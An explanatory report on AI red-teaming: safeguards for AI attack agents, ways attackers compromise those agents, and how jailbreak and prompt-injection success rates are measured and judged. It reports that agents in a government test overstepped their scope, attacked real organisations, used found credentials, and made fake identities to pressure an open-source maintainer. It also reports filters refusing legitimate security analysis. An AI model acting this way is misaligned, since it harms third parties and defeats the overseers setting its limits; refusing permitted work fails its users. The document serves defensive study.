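The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

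In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. Later agents also found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. The ten runs were therefore not independent, and the rate could be quite different in another set of tests.

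AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nothing was monitoring the tests in real time.

OpenAI notes that AISI's instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain what agents were allowed to do on the internet. Some runs also had faulty instructions that seemed to leave no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without this fault. AISI now requires a justification for internet access, is building monitoring that can block actions during a run, and is adding checks that each task has a solution within its scope.

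### What carries over to a company testing itself

A company that tests itself with a commercial model usually has protections that these tests lacked. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

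The same filters can also get in the way of legitimate security work. Claude Code refused to take part in the university test. The Record reported that Hugging Face's own security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged attack events with frontier models, but their filters blocked the work, so the team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A company whose AI attacker keeps refusing will be tempted to use a less restricted model, which would bring it closer to the conditions of that summer.

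Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This offers little reassurance for automated red teaming, where the owner tells the agent to attack a network that has real connections to other companies.

Good defences may make the problem worse. If the furniture company has fixed most of its weaknesses, its AI attacker will spend hours without finding a permitted way in, like an agent stuck on one of the 198 unsolved tasks. Anthropic and AISI want testers to confirm beforehand that a task has a solution, but a company tests its network because it doesn't know whether there is a way in. It can instead set a time limit and tell the agent that "no route found" is an acceptable result.

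### When the defended system attacks the tester

An AI attacker chooses its next step from what it reads on the defended system, such as web pages, files and error messages. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) studied what someone who controls that material could do to the tester. They examined 12 popular open-source attack agents with the available protections switched on. They assumed an opponent who controlled only the system under test and knew nothing about the tester or its software.

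| What the opponent could do | Agents affected |
|---|---|
| Run code in the environment where the agent runs its tools | 12 of 12 |
| Turn the agent against other targets | 12 of 12 |
| Steal secrets, such as the keys to the model service | 11 of 12 |
| Keep some control after the environment is reset | 11 of 12 |
| Take over the tester's own computer or gain access to its network | 10 of 12 |

These counts include attacks that the researchers considered likely to work but that depend on outside conditions. The first step succeeded almost every time, even against agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the hidden instructions of an ordinary prompt injection. A filter that detects only such instructions would therefore be a poor defence.

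The later steps exploited more familiar faults in the software around the model, mainly weak barriers between its parts and unnecessarily broad access rights. Three of the agents had no sandbox, so the first step led directly to the tester's computer. STRIX and Artemis, apparently the same ARTEMIS that Lin and colleagues tested, were the two agents that withstood the last step.

Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing the software on the assumption that the model will behave maliciously, and limiting what it can reach. This offers protection both when an opponent misleads the model and when the model misinterprets its instructions.

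If a defended system's content can influence the tester, it can also influence the report, which threatens the test's independence. The study focused on taking over machines, but an opponent who can run code where the agent uses its tools could presumably also change the results those tools return. An intruder already on the network would have a reason to do this, as would a supplier who wants its product to pass.

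It could also happen by accident. Suppose an old file on one of the furniture company's servers describes the server as switched off and awaiting disposal. An agent may accept this and skip the rest of its tests there, and the final report will list no weaknesses on a machine the agent did not properly test. The company can catch some of these gaps by comparing the report with network logs stored where neither the agent nor the machines under test can change them.

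Monitors have a similar weakness when they rely on the agent's account. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. However, Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

### Isolation and realism

The safest place for an AI attacker is a copy of the company's systems with no route to anything else, like the environments Amazon uses for its detection tests. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to use a sandbox with no internet access by default, and to check before every test that it is sealed (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The only outside connection should be to the model, and its keys should be stored outside the sandbox. Before the main test, the testers should also have the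 model try to escape under close supervision.

Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, reported that Accenture's cybersecurity lead, Harpreet Sidhu, thinks physical disconnection from the internet "isn't optional anymore". To disconnect, a company that rents its model over the internet would have to switch to one it can run on its own machines, which rules out most of the strongest models.

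Isolation also makes the test less realistic. Irregular argues that some scenarios need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. A sealed copy of the furniture company's network would not contain the delivery firm's forgotten login and might not include last week's firewall change. If the agent fails there, the company learns less about its real network than it would from a live test.

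A partial connection keeps some of that realism, but it needs its own protection, as the package service at OpenAI shows. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes two separate layers of network controls for risky work, so that a failure in one should not open a way out. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

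A reasonable compromise is to let the agent explore freely in a copy of the network, then repeat only its successful attacks on the live network, with a person approving each step. This greatly reduces the risk of surprises, but the company still won't find weaknesses that exist only in the live network. Looking for those requires some live exploration, which makes the remaining safeguards more important.

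### Safeguards on a live network

The university test ran on a live network, and none of its agents left their scope. Lin and colleagues gave the testers a written list of the subnets they could attack and made everything else off limits, including suppliers and cloud providers. They also prohibited any action that could cause an outage, destroy data, lock accounts or deceive people.

A written scope is easy to produce, but its wording matters. Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because a false statement about the environment can lead a model to treat real systems as simulated. The scope also limits what the test can show, because a real intruder may well start with something the scope forbids, such as deceiving an employee or breaking into a supplier.

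A member of the research team watched each agent session and could end it by stopping the agent's process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. The observers were computer science students with security experience and training from the university's IT department. At the study's rate of $60 an hour for a professional, a full-time observer would raise the cost of the cheaper ARTEMIS configuration from $18 to $78 an hour. One person would also struggle to follow eight sub-agents at once, let alone dozens.

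Automated monitoring is cheaper and can act sooner. Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape or to probe the environment aggressively. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But Irregular warns that ordinary security monitoring flags most of what a legitimate AI attacker does, so a useful monitor has to take the scope of the test into account. For example, an attempt to log in to the furniture company's own mail server would be normal during a test, but an attempt to log in to its payroll provider should stop the run.

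Someone from the university's IT department also watched the network's logs for trouble and, unlike the agent's observer, could see the effects on the machines under attack. The university was not testing its blue team, but a company that wants to do so can give this job to the small control team used in financial tests.

Restricted credentials limit the damage if the other safeguards fail. The university's agents started with only a student's permissions, so the test also fairly imitated an attack through a stolen student account. It could not show directly what an intruder with an administrator's password would do. A company can grant more access later to test this, but it should also decide in advance what the agent may do with passwords it finds. At OpenAI, agents had no such limit and used credentials they found online to get into other people's accounts. The furniture company could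 let its agent try a password on the company's own servers and require a person's approval anywhere else.

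## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Deciding whether an AI attacker's attempt worked requires evidence other than the attacker's own account, as ARTEMIS's false login report showed. That evidence can be an effect that a program observes, a person's verdict or a model's verdict. The kind of attack largely determines which of these is available.

| Attack on the furniture company | What a program can check | What needs a person or a model |
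|---|---|---|
| Memory flaw in its software | The software crashes on the attacker's input | Whether the crash is of any use to an intruder |
| Break-in to a server | The attacker returns a secret string planted there | Whether the attacker broke a rule on the way |
| Injected instruction to send out the customer list | An email containing the list leaves the company | Whether the assistant's reply hides this from the user |
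| Jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write a scam letter | Little more than whether the reply contains a refusal phrase | Whether the letter would help a scammer |

### Effects that a program can check

An observable effect is usually the best evidence that an attack succeeded. MDASH proves a memory flaw by crashing the program, and Amazon matches its agents' reports against logs. Many attacks on AI assistants also end in an action that leaves a trace. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, applies yes/no checks to the agent's tool calls and the emails it sent. It scores the attack separately from the user's task, because an assistant can write a good reply about a late order and still send out the customer list. Where the outcome is free text, the check first extracts the relevant field, such as the body of one email. A model then answers one narrow question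 about that field three times, and the benchmark takes the majority answer.

ACEA, by Shen and colleagues, lets testers specify in advance what would prove a leak, such as a fake account number. If that number appears in the output, ACEA counts the attack as successful without using the judge model and records the match so that anyone can check the verdict later.

A program that checks whether an attack succeeded finds only what it was written to look for. If it searches the assistant's output for the customer file, it will miss an attack that gets the assistant to describe the company's ten best customers in its own words. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of five benchmarks relied mainly on strict checks of this kind, and warned that such checks miss real successes and so understate the success rate.

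Testers also have to decide how far an attack must get to count as a success. The benchmark *LivePI* (2026) records separately whether the agent took concrete steps towards the attacker's goal and whether the attacker achieved it. If the assistant tries to send the customer list and the mail server blocks it, the agent has taken such steps but the attacker has not achieved the goal. The company needs both results because the first measures its model's behaviour and the second measures the whole system's.

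Dziemian and colleagues judged attacks in two ways in the prompt injection competition that OpenAI later used to test GPT-Red. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model scored how well the agent's final answer concealed it. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both, seven used only the program and two used only the model.

### Checking a model's verdict against people

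People can judge almost any outcome, but they are slow. At the 2024 DEF CON event, CSET saw a team of judges spend the whole weekend assessing every report by hand. Experts also disagree with each other, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard.

In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) used a program, a model and human experts to judge whether a hacking agent stays within its permitted scope. They built 30 tasks in which the agent could reach a secret string only by doing something the scope forbade. Eight models made 1,440 attempts under a stated scope, and in 227 of them the agent submitted the string, which proved a violation.

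A judge model read the remaining runs and flagged 331 more. In 46 of these, the string appeared in the agent's tool output but the agent never submitted it. In the other 285, according to the judge, the agent crossed the boundary without finding the string. Checking only for submitted strings would therefore have missed more than half of the suspected violations.

To test the judge, an expert labelled 100 of the unproven runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 runs that the judge had flagged and found no violations in the 50 that it had cleared. At that confirmation rate, about 240 of the 331 extra violations were real, still more than the program proved. The judge could have missed some violations, because finding none in a sample of 50 is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6% across the 882 runs it cleared. The expert's labels are also debatable,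 since five experts who labelled a different set of 100 runs all agreed on only 68.

Agreement is much easier when the question is narrow. *PISmith* (2026) asked whether a model had carried out a specific injected task, such as promoting a product. Two people agreed with each other on all 200 cases and with the judge model on 196. In the other four, the judge had counted a partial or ambiguous result as a success. *PISmith* concludes that the judge wrongly flags at most 2% of cases, but that is a share of all 200 cases, not of the failed attacks. If half of the attacks had failed, the judge would have wrongly flagged 4% of the failures. When successes are rare, the error rate among failures matters most.

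### What a success rate estimates

Once a judge has ruled on every attempt, testers usually summarise the verdicts as an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks or of attack goals that the judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this rate as an estimate, much as a survival rate in a medical trial is an estimate for future patients. To say what it estimates, testers need a threat model with three parts:

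- **Success criteria** define exactly which responses count as undesirable.
- **A distribution of goals** describes what attackers want and how common each goal is.
- **Attack conditions** describe what the attacker knows, what it may use, and other limits on the attack.

Together with a rule for counting repeated tries, these define a probability. For a single try per goal it is:

- α = P(s(response, goal) = 1), for a goal drawn at random from the distribution

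Here s applies the success criteria perfectly, giving 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Nobody has access to s in practice, so testers use a judge instead, and they replace the distribution of goals with a finite list. They want to measure α, but the success rate they report is the judge's result on that list.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another would fail this condition, however large the trials. The second, measurement validity, requires that each reported rate accurately measure its underlying probability.

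A poor list of goals can violate the second condition before any judge is involved. One well-known evaluation used 160 requests that supposedly violated AI companies' usage policies, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered one of its ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly harmless. The evaluation counts an answer to a harmless request as a successful attack, even though the model is right to answer it.

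### One try or a hundred

Suppose an attack on the furniture company's assistant works on 2% of tries. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

- P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.02 and K = 100, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The company could truthfully report either 2% or 87% for the same assistant and attack. The two numbers estimate different probabilities, so comparing them fails the test of conceptual coherence.

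Some published comparisons are misleading because they give one method more tries than another. One study reported an 89% success rate for its own method, which varied the settings that control a model's randomness, against 31% for an established rival called GCG. The new method had 392 tries at each request and needed to succeed only once, whereas GCG had only one try. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

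Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful requests, sampling 49 responses to each request at each of 49 settings. The single-try success rate stayed at about 20% at nearly all settings. The best-of-49 rate rose with randomness because more requests went from almost no chance of success per try to a small chance, which makes at least one success in 49 tries likely.

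They then sent 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 model without using any attack method, repeating each one unchanged 50 times at a high-randomness setting. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 elaborate jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, anyone selling an attack tool on its best-of-50 success rate should first show that it beats sending the same request unchanged 50 times.

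The number of tries allowed can also change which attack ranks higher. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story with one that repeatedly rewrites the request. The story succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, while rewriting succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses each. When both had at most five responses, the story succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

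The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard. If one goal in ten is reached on 20% of tries and the other nine are never reached, the average is still 2%, but 100 tries reach only 10% of goals instead of 87%. Figures that Anthropic published in July 2026 come close to this pattern. An automated attacker had 200 tries at each test scenario against Claude Opus 5, with no extra safeguards. It succeeded on 0.56% of tries in coding and 0.54% in tasks on a computer screen. If the scenarios were equally hard, both rates would imply at least one success in about two thirds of them. The attacker succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios and one of 14 screen scenarios. Someone who saw only the 0.54% average could not tell that all the screen successes came from one scenario, which needs fixing.

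*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles such differences by giving each goal its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of goals still not achieved after N tries shrinks in proportion to N^−a, where a is a parameter of the curve. This is much slower than the exponential decline in the simple formula, so the two methods give very different answers when a company extrapolates from ten tries to ten thousand.

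The success rate also depends on whether it counts every attempt or only those submitted for judging. Participants in the prompt injection competition submitted about a quarter of their attempts, so their success rate was 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

### When successes are rare, false alarms dominate

The second condition, measurement validity, depends heavily on the judge. For single tries, the rate a judge reports is on average:

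- reported rate = (share of successes caught × α) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − α))

Suppose the furniture company runs 10,000 attacks, of which 1% succeed, and its judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failures. The judge flags 585 attacks as successes, 90 correctly and 495 wrongly. The reported success rate is therefore 5.85%, and about 85% of the reported successes are false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found the same effect in content moderation. When only one item in a thousand breaks the rules, wrongly flagging one acceptable item in a thousand makes about half of all detections false.

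An automated judge can report roughly the right success rate and still send engineers to the wrong cases. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses, in which a person had found 48 successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation classifier caught 13 of the 48 and flagged 45 other responses, so 78% of the successes it reported were false by the person's labels. Its overall success rate of 5.6% was still close to the person's 4.6%, because the 35 successes it missed nearly offset the 45 false alarms.

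The eight judges also gave conflicting results on which model was safer. The person's labels gave attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance. The moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%, and another classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%. Many of the moderation classifier's false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs. The other classifier mostly missed fake news and fake reviews. Only one person labelled the responses, and others might label some of them differently, but a refusal is not a successful attack under any reasonable definition of harm.

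Researchers often leave the definition of harm to the judge. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. The cutoff on a judge's scale can also change the result. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes but 1.3% when only 5s did.

Repeating an attack makes a false alarm more likely. Even if nobody can break an assistant, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of failures will report at least one success in 100 tries on 99% of goals, assuming its mistakes are independent. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times each. A judge that looked only for the absence of refusal phrases reported success on all 50 requests, and a model judge reported success on half. An informal check by hand found success on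 about 42%. None of the judges had reported a success when the model answered each request once, so repeating the requests did expose a real weakness, but the judge that looked for refusal phrases made it appear more than twice as large as the hand check did.

Attacks that translated the request into languages such as Zulu had a success rate of 96.0% under the same crude judge, the highest of eight methods, but only 2.7% under the model judge, the lowest. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 responses from one target model and found that in 31 of them the target had simply translated the request back into English.

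*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest recent check of such judges, compared four of them with 6,642 human labels on responses from five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. For one judge and one target model, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. These results exaggerate how often judges go wrong in everyday use, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. That left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But flagged responses are the ones that get reported as successes, so the finding matters for anyone who publishes an attack success rate.

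These errors inflated success rates most for attacks that make many tries. One method, which makes as many as 10,000 tries per request, had the highest reported success rate in one comparison but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the company knows its judge's error rates, it can solve the equation above for the true rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which statisticians introduced in 1978 and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to model judges:

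- estimated true rate = (reported rate − share of failures wrongly flagged) / (share of successes caught − share of failures wrongly flagged)

In the example, (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives 0.01, which matches the true rate of 1%. Caldwell and colleagues applied this correction to the runs their program could not classify. It raised the estimated share of runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within scope from 70.0% to 77.4%.

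When successes are rare, a small mistake about the judge's error rate can greatly distort the corrected estimate. If the company thinks its judge wrongly flags 4% of failed attacks as successes, but the true figure is 5%, it will estimate a success rate of 2.2%, more than twice the real one. If it thinks the figure is 6%, the estimate will be negative. The company would need to label about 1,800 failed attacks by hand to measure a 5% error rate to within one percentage point. Reading all 585 reported successes is less work and removes the false alarms directly, though it doesn't find the ten successes the judge missed.

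No correction formula helps if the judge misses everything. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of customer transactions flagged no defects where human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected estimate was still zero or less.

### This quarter against last quarter

Suppose the furniture company reports a success rate of 5.85% in one quarter and 1.9% in the next. The company may have done nothing except buy a better judge, though the manager responsible for the assistant would naturally call the drop an improvement. If 1% of attacks still succeed, and the new judge still catches 90% of them but wrongly flags only 1% of failed attacks, the company will report 1.9%.

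The company can avoid this mistake by saving every response in full and running the new judge over last quarter's responses. A spreadsheet of passes and failures can't be judged again. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments partly because other researchers' logs lacked the necessary detail.

If the success rate rises after the company replaces its attacker, the assistant may be no weaker than before. For example, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an automated attacker never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in tasks on a computer screen, even with 200 tries, when the model reasoned before acting. It promised stronger attacks, and in July 2026 it reported a success rate of 7.14% against the later Opus 4.8 in the same kind of task. The stronger attacks could explain the whole difference, so the two results do not by themselves show that the newer model was easier to hijack.

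Anthropic also changed how it judged attacks on browser agents. In November it used a model as the judge, and accepted some false alarms so that the model would miss almost no successful attacks. By July a program in the test environment checked whether each attack had worked. Anthropic therefore ran its older models through the new tests, which makes the comparison much fairer. In the browser test, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. Both models reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards.

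Testing two models with the same attacks can still favour one of them. For the coding test, Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against an earlier set of models and then used them on the latest ones. If the earlier set included Opus 4.8, the attacks may have succeeded more often against it (7.03%, compared with 0.56% for Opus 5) partly because they were tailored to it. The furniture company would have the same problem if it tested a new assistant with attacks developed against the old one. It could instead let the attacker adapt to each version separately, with the same number of tries.

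Changing the product can also change the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply that it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Suppose the furniture company's new assistant quotes suspicious instructions back to the user as a warning. A judge that mistakes the quotation for obedience will report more successful attacks, even though the assistant has become safer. Some judges also favour text from their own model family, so switching to another developer's model can change the reported rate.

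*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a judge's measured error rates on a new model assumes that the judge makes the same errors with that model. The company should therefore have people label a fresh sample of responses whenever the product changes, including some that the judge counted as failed attacks as well as some it flagged as successful.

### When a rate is unnecessary

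Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming that produces rates for comparison. Much red teaming only looks for examples of what can go wrong, including failures that nobody had thought of, and a single example proves that a failure is possible. If one supplier's email gets the assistant to send out the customer list, and the mail log confirms it, the company can start a repair without knowing whether the attack works on 2% of tries or 20%. It would need the rate to decide whether to fix this fault before another, or to check that a partial repair had helped.

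## What it means when the attacker finds little or nothing

Suppose the furniture company's AI attacker runs all weekend and reports no successful attacks. The network and the assistant may be secure, but the same report could come from a test that went wrong:

- The attacker's model refused the work.
- The attacker stopped early or got stuck.
- The test covered too few systems or too few kinds of attack.
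- The attacker was too weak.
- The assistant's model had already trained on this attacker's attacks.
- The assistant's model recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

Several of these can happen at once, and a count of zero findings does not distinguish between them.

### Three empty reports from a network full of flaws

The ten professionals found 49 different flaws in the university network that ARTEMIS attacked, and each found at least one critical flaw that gave control of a system. Yet three of the AI agents that Lin and colleagues tested there found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled. A company that looked only at the number of findings would have treated all three results as clean reports.

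An outright refusal is easy to spot in the log, but a partial one is harder to notice. An agent might scan the network, decline to exploit what it finds, and report that it confirmed no vulnerabilities. The report should therefore list both the actions that the model declined and the attacks that it ran. If the developer changes the model's filters between two tests, a drop in findings may only mean that the attacker now refuses more often.

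Agents that accept the work may still stop too soon. Codex and CyAgent ended their runs within two hours, whereas the professionals kept submitting flaws throughout their allotted time. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about particular flaws, it was less likely to find the intended flaw in trials where it submitted more findings. They think it moved on from a machine once it had something to report. A machine with one trivial entry in the report may therefore still have a serious flaw that the agent never looked for.

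Tests also need more time as defences improve. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, the time expert testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way, but a one-hour test would have found a universal jailbreak only in the older model.

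### How much a single tester misses

The most successful professionals on the university network each found only 13 of the 49 flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found the same remote-control device, and six found a flaw in a server-management console. Their other findings overlapped little.

The totals allow a rough estimate of what all ten missed together. The professionals made 69 valid reports. If the two popular flaws account for 14 of them, the other 47 flaws share 55 reports, so at least 39 flaws had only one finder. Statisticians use a rule called the Good–Turing estimate for such cases:

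- chance that the next report describes a new flaw ≈ reports of flaws with one finder / all reports

Here that is at least 39/69, or 57%. If an eleventh professional of similar ability had joined, more than half of their valid findings would probably have been new. The estimate treats the reports as random draws, which they weren't, but it shows roughly how incomplete one test of a large network can be. The furniture company's network is much smaller, so a single test may cover more of it.

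A test can also cover every system and still leave out a kind of attack. By 2024, several defences had cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks to nearly 0%, but those attacks had all tried to break the model within a single exchange. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) found that the defences did not give the same protection in conversations with expert human testers. GPT-Red has had less training on long conversations, so it could also miss attacks that take several exchanges.

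### Old attacks against adaptive ones

Many clean results come from replaying a fixed collection of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. An adaptive attacker proposes several candidate attacks, scores how close each comes to working, and uses the best to write the next batch. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

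The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show how misleading a fixed attack can be. The researchers' standard injection never worked on the model, either without an added defence or with any of the seven they tested. An adaptive search then succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one. The median successful search needed between 38 and 110 tries, depending on the defence. A company that tested one of these defences with only the standard injection would have seen a 0% success rate and might have credited the defence, even though the injection also failed without it.

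The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked AI agents and could watch how each agent responded. The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 tries per scenario. A company that relied on the search alone would have counted as safe nine scenarios that people broke.

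More tries would probably not have closed the gap, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries. Nasr and colleagues think restarting the search several times would have helped more, since results varied a lot between runs. When a report lists many tries but few or no successful attacks, the attacker may therefore have spent most of its time stuck on the same idea.

### How GPT-Red could beat people nine months later

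GPT-Red outperformed people by 84% to 13% in July 2026, which is consistent with the contest result because the two comparisons use different measures of human success. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, whereas OpenAI's 13% appears to be an average over human attacks. Hundreds of people can together break every scenario even if most of their attempts fail.

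Only three participants in the 2025 contest attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the automated search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The average success rate of volunteer attackers can also be a poor measure of a defence's strength. In one of the contest's challenges, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded when a filter called PromptGuard protected it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference more likely reflects who attempted each version and how often they resubmitted an attack that worked.

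The 2025 search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, to rewrite its attacks, while OpenAI had trained GPT-Red specifically to attack. A trained attacker may now beat the typical human attack by a wide margin and still miss some attacks that a large group of people would find. Neither comparison tests this, because neither measures a trained attacker against the combined efforts of hundreds of people.

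### When the target outgrows the attacker

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how an attacker's success depends on the difference in ability between attacker and target. They measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. They ran four jailbreak methods on more than 600 pairs of models, using attackers that would not refuse to attack. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

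More capable models were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. The researchers expressed the relationship on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%:

- logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))
- gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)
- logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The last line uses their median values across targets. If attacker and target have the same score, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. An attacker that scores 62%, about as high as the best attacker in the study, has a predicted success rate of 5% against a target that scores 85%.

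Suppose the furniture company upgrades its assistant from a model that scores 62% to one that scores 85%, but keeps an attacker that scores 62%. The formula predicts that the attack success rate will fall from 31% to 5%. This improvement holds against attackers of that strength, but criminals can upgrade too. Against an attacker that also scores 85%, the predicted rate is 31% again. The company should therefore upgrade its attacker at least as often as its assistant, and record which attacker model it used in each test.

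The formula is only a rough guide. It comes from jailbreaks rather than network attacks, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that a model trained specifically to attack may do much better than its general ability suggests. GPT-Red is probably an example, since it began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and became a better attacker than the original.

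The researchers also forecast that human testers would become less effective as models surpassed them. That may turn out to be right, but human testers at the UK AI Security Institute were still finding jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's safeguards in 2026.

### Testing GPT-5.6 with the attacker that trained it

According to OpenAI, about one in 2,000 (0.05%) of GPT-Red's direct injections still works on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a direct injection, the person chatting with the model tries to override the developer's instructions, for instance to make it reveal a PIN. The figure is an average over all GPT-Red's attempts in environments that OpenAI kept out of training. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on other GPT-Red attacks, and the model's failure rate was much higher in some other tests. The table's figures come from Wallace and colleagues, except the one for GPT-Red's strongest attacks, which comes from The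 Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*.

| Test | How often GPT-5.6 failed |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections in held-out environments | 0.05% |
| New injections by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | under 4% |
| "Fake chain-of-thought" attacks | under 10% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | under 23% |
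| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | 11% to just under 50% |

The last row includes attacks that OpenAI selected because they had worked well before, and some of the failures may be errors in labelling or scoring. The tests also left out the safeguards that surround the model in a finished product. Even so, quoting only the 0.05% would give a very incomplete picture. That figure also isn't the most relevant one for the furniture company, whose main worry is an instruction hidden in a supplier's email.

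None of the competition's human attacks from 2025 worked on GPT-5.6, but GPT-Red still succeeded occasionally when it could write new attacks for the same scenarios.

It is harder to judge how well GPT-5.6 would resist a different attacker. Nasr and colleagues found that three earlier defences based on training against known attacks gave almost no protection from adaptive attacks. For one of them, MetaSecAlign, the reported attack success rate was 2%, and the adaptive search raised it to 96%. The researchers expect training to give real robustness only if the attacks keep adapting during training, and then only against the kinds of attack included in it.

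The evidence for GPT-5.6 is stronger than the evidence for those defences. GPT-Red had trained against defenders that were also improving, and GPT-5.6 resisted most of its new attacks as well as the stored ones. Wallace and colleagues also found large gains on TensorTrust, an outside collection of direct injections. These results are good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red and attackers that use similar methods. To show that it resists other attackers, OpenAI would need tests by people or models that had no part in the training and could adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

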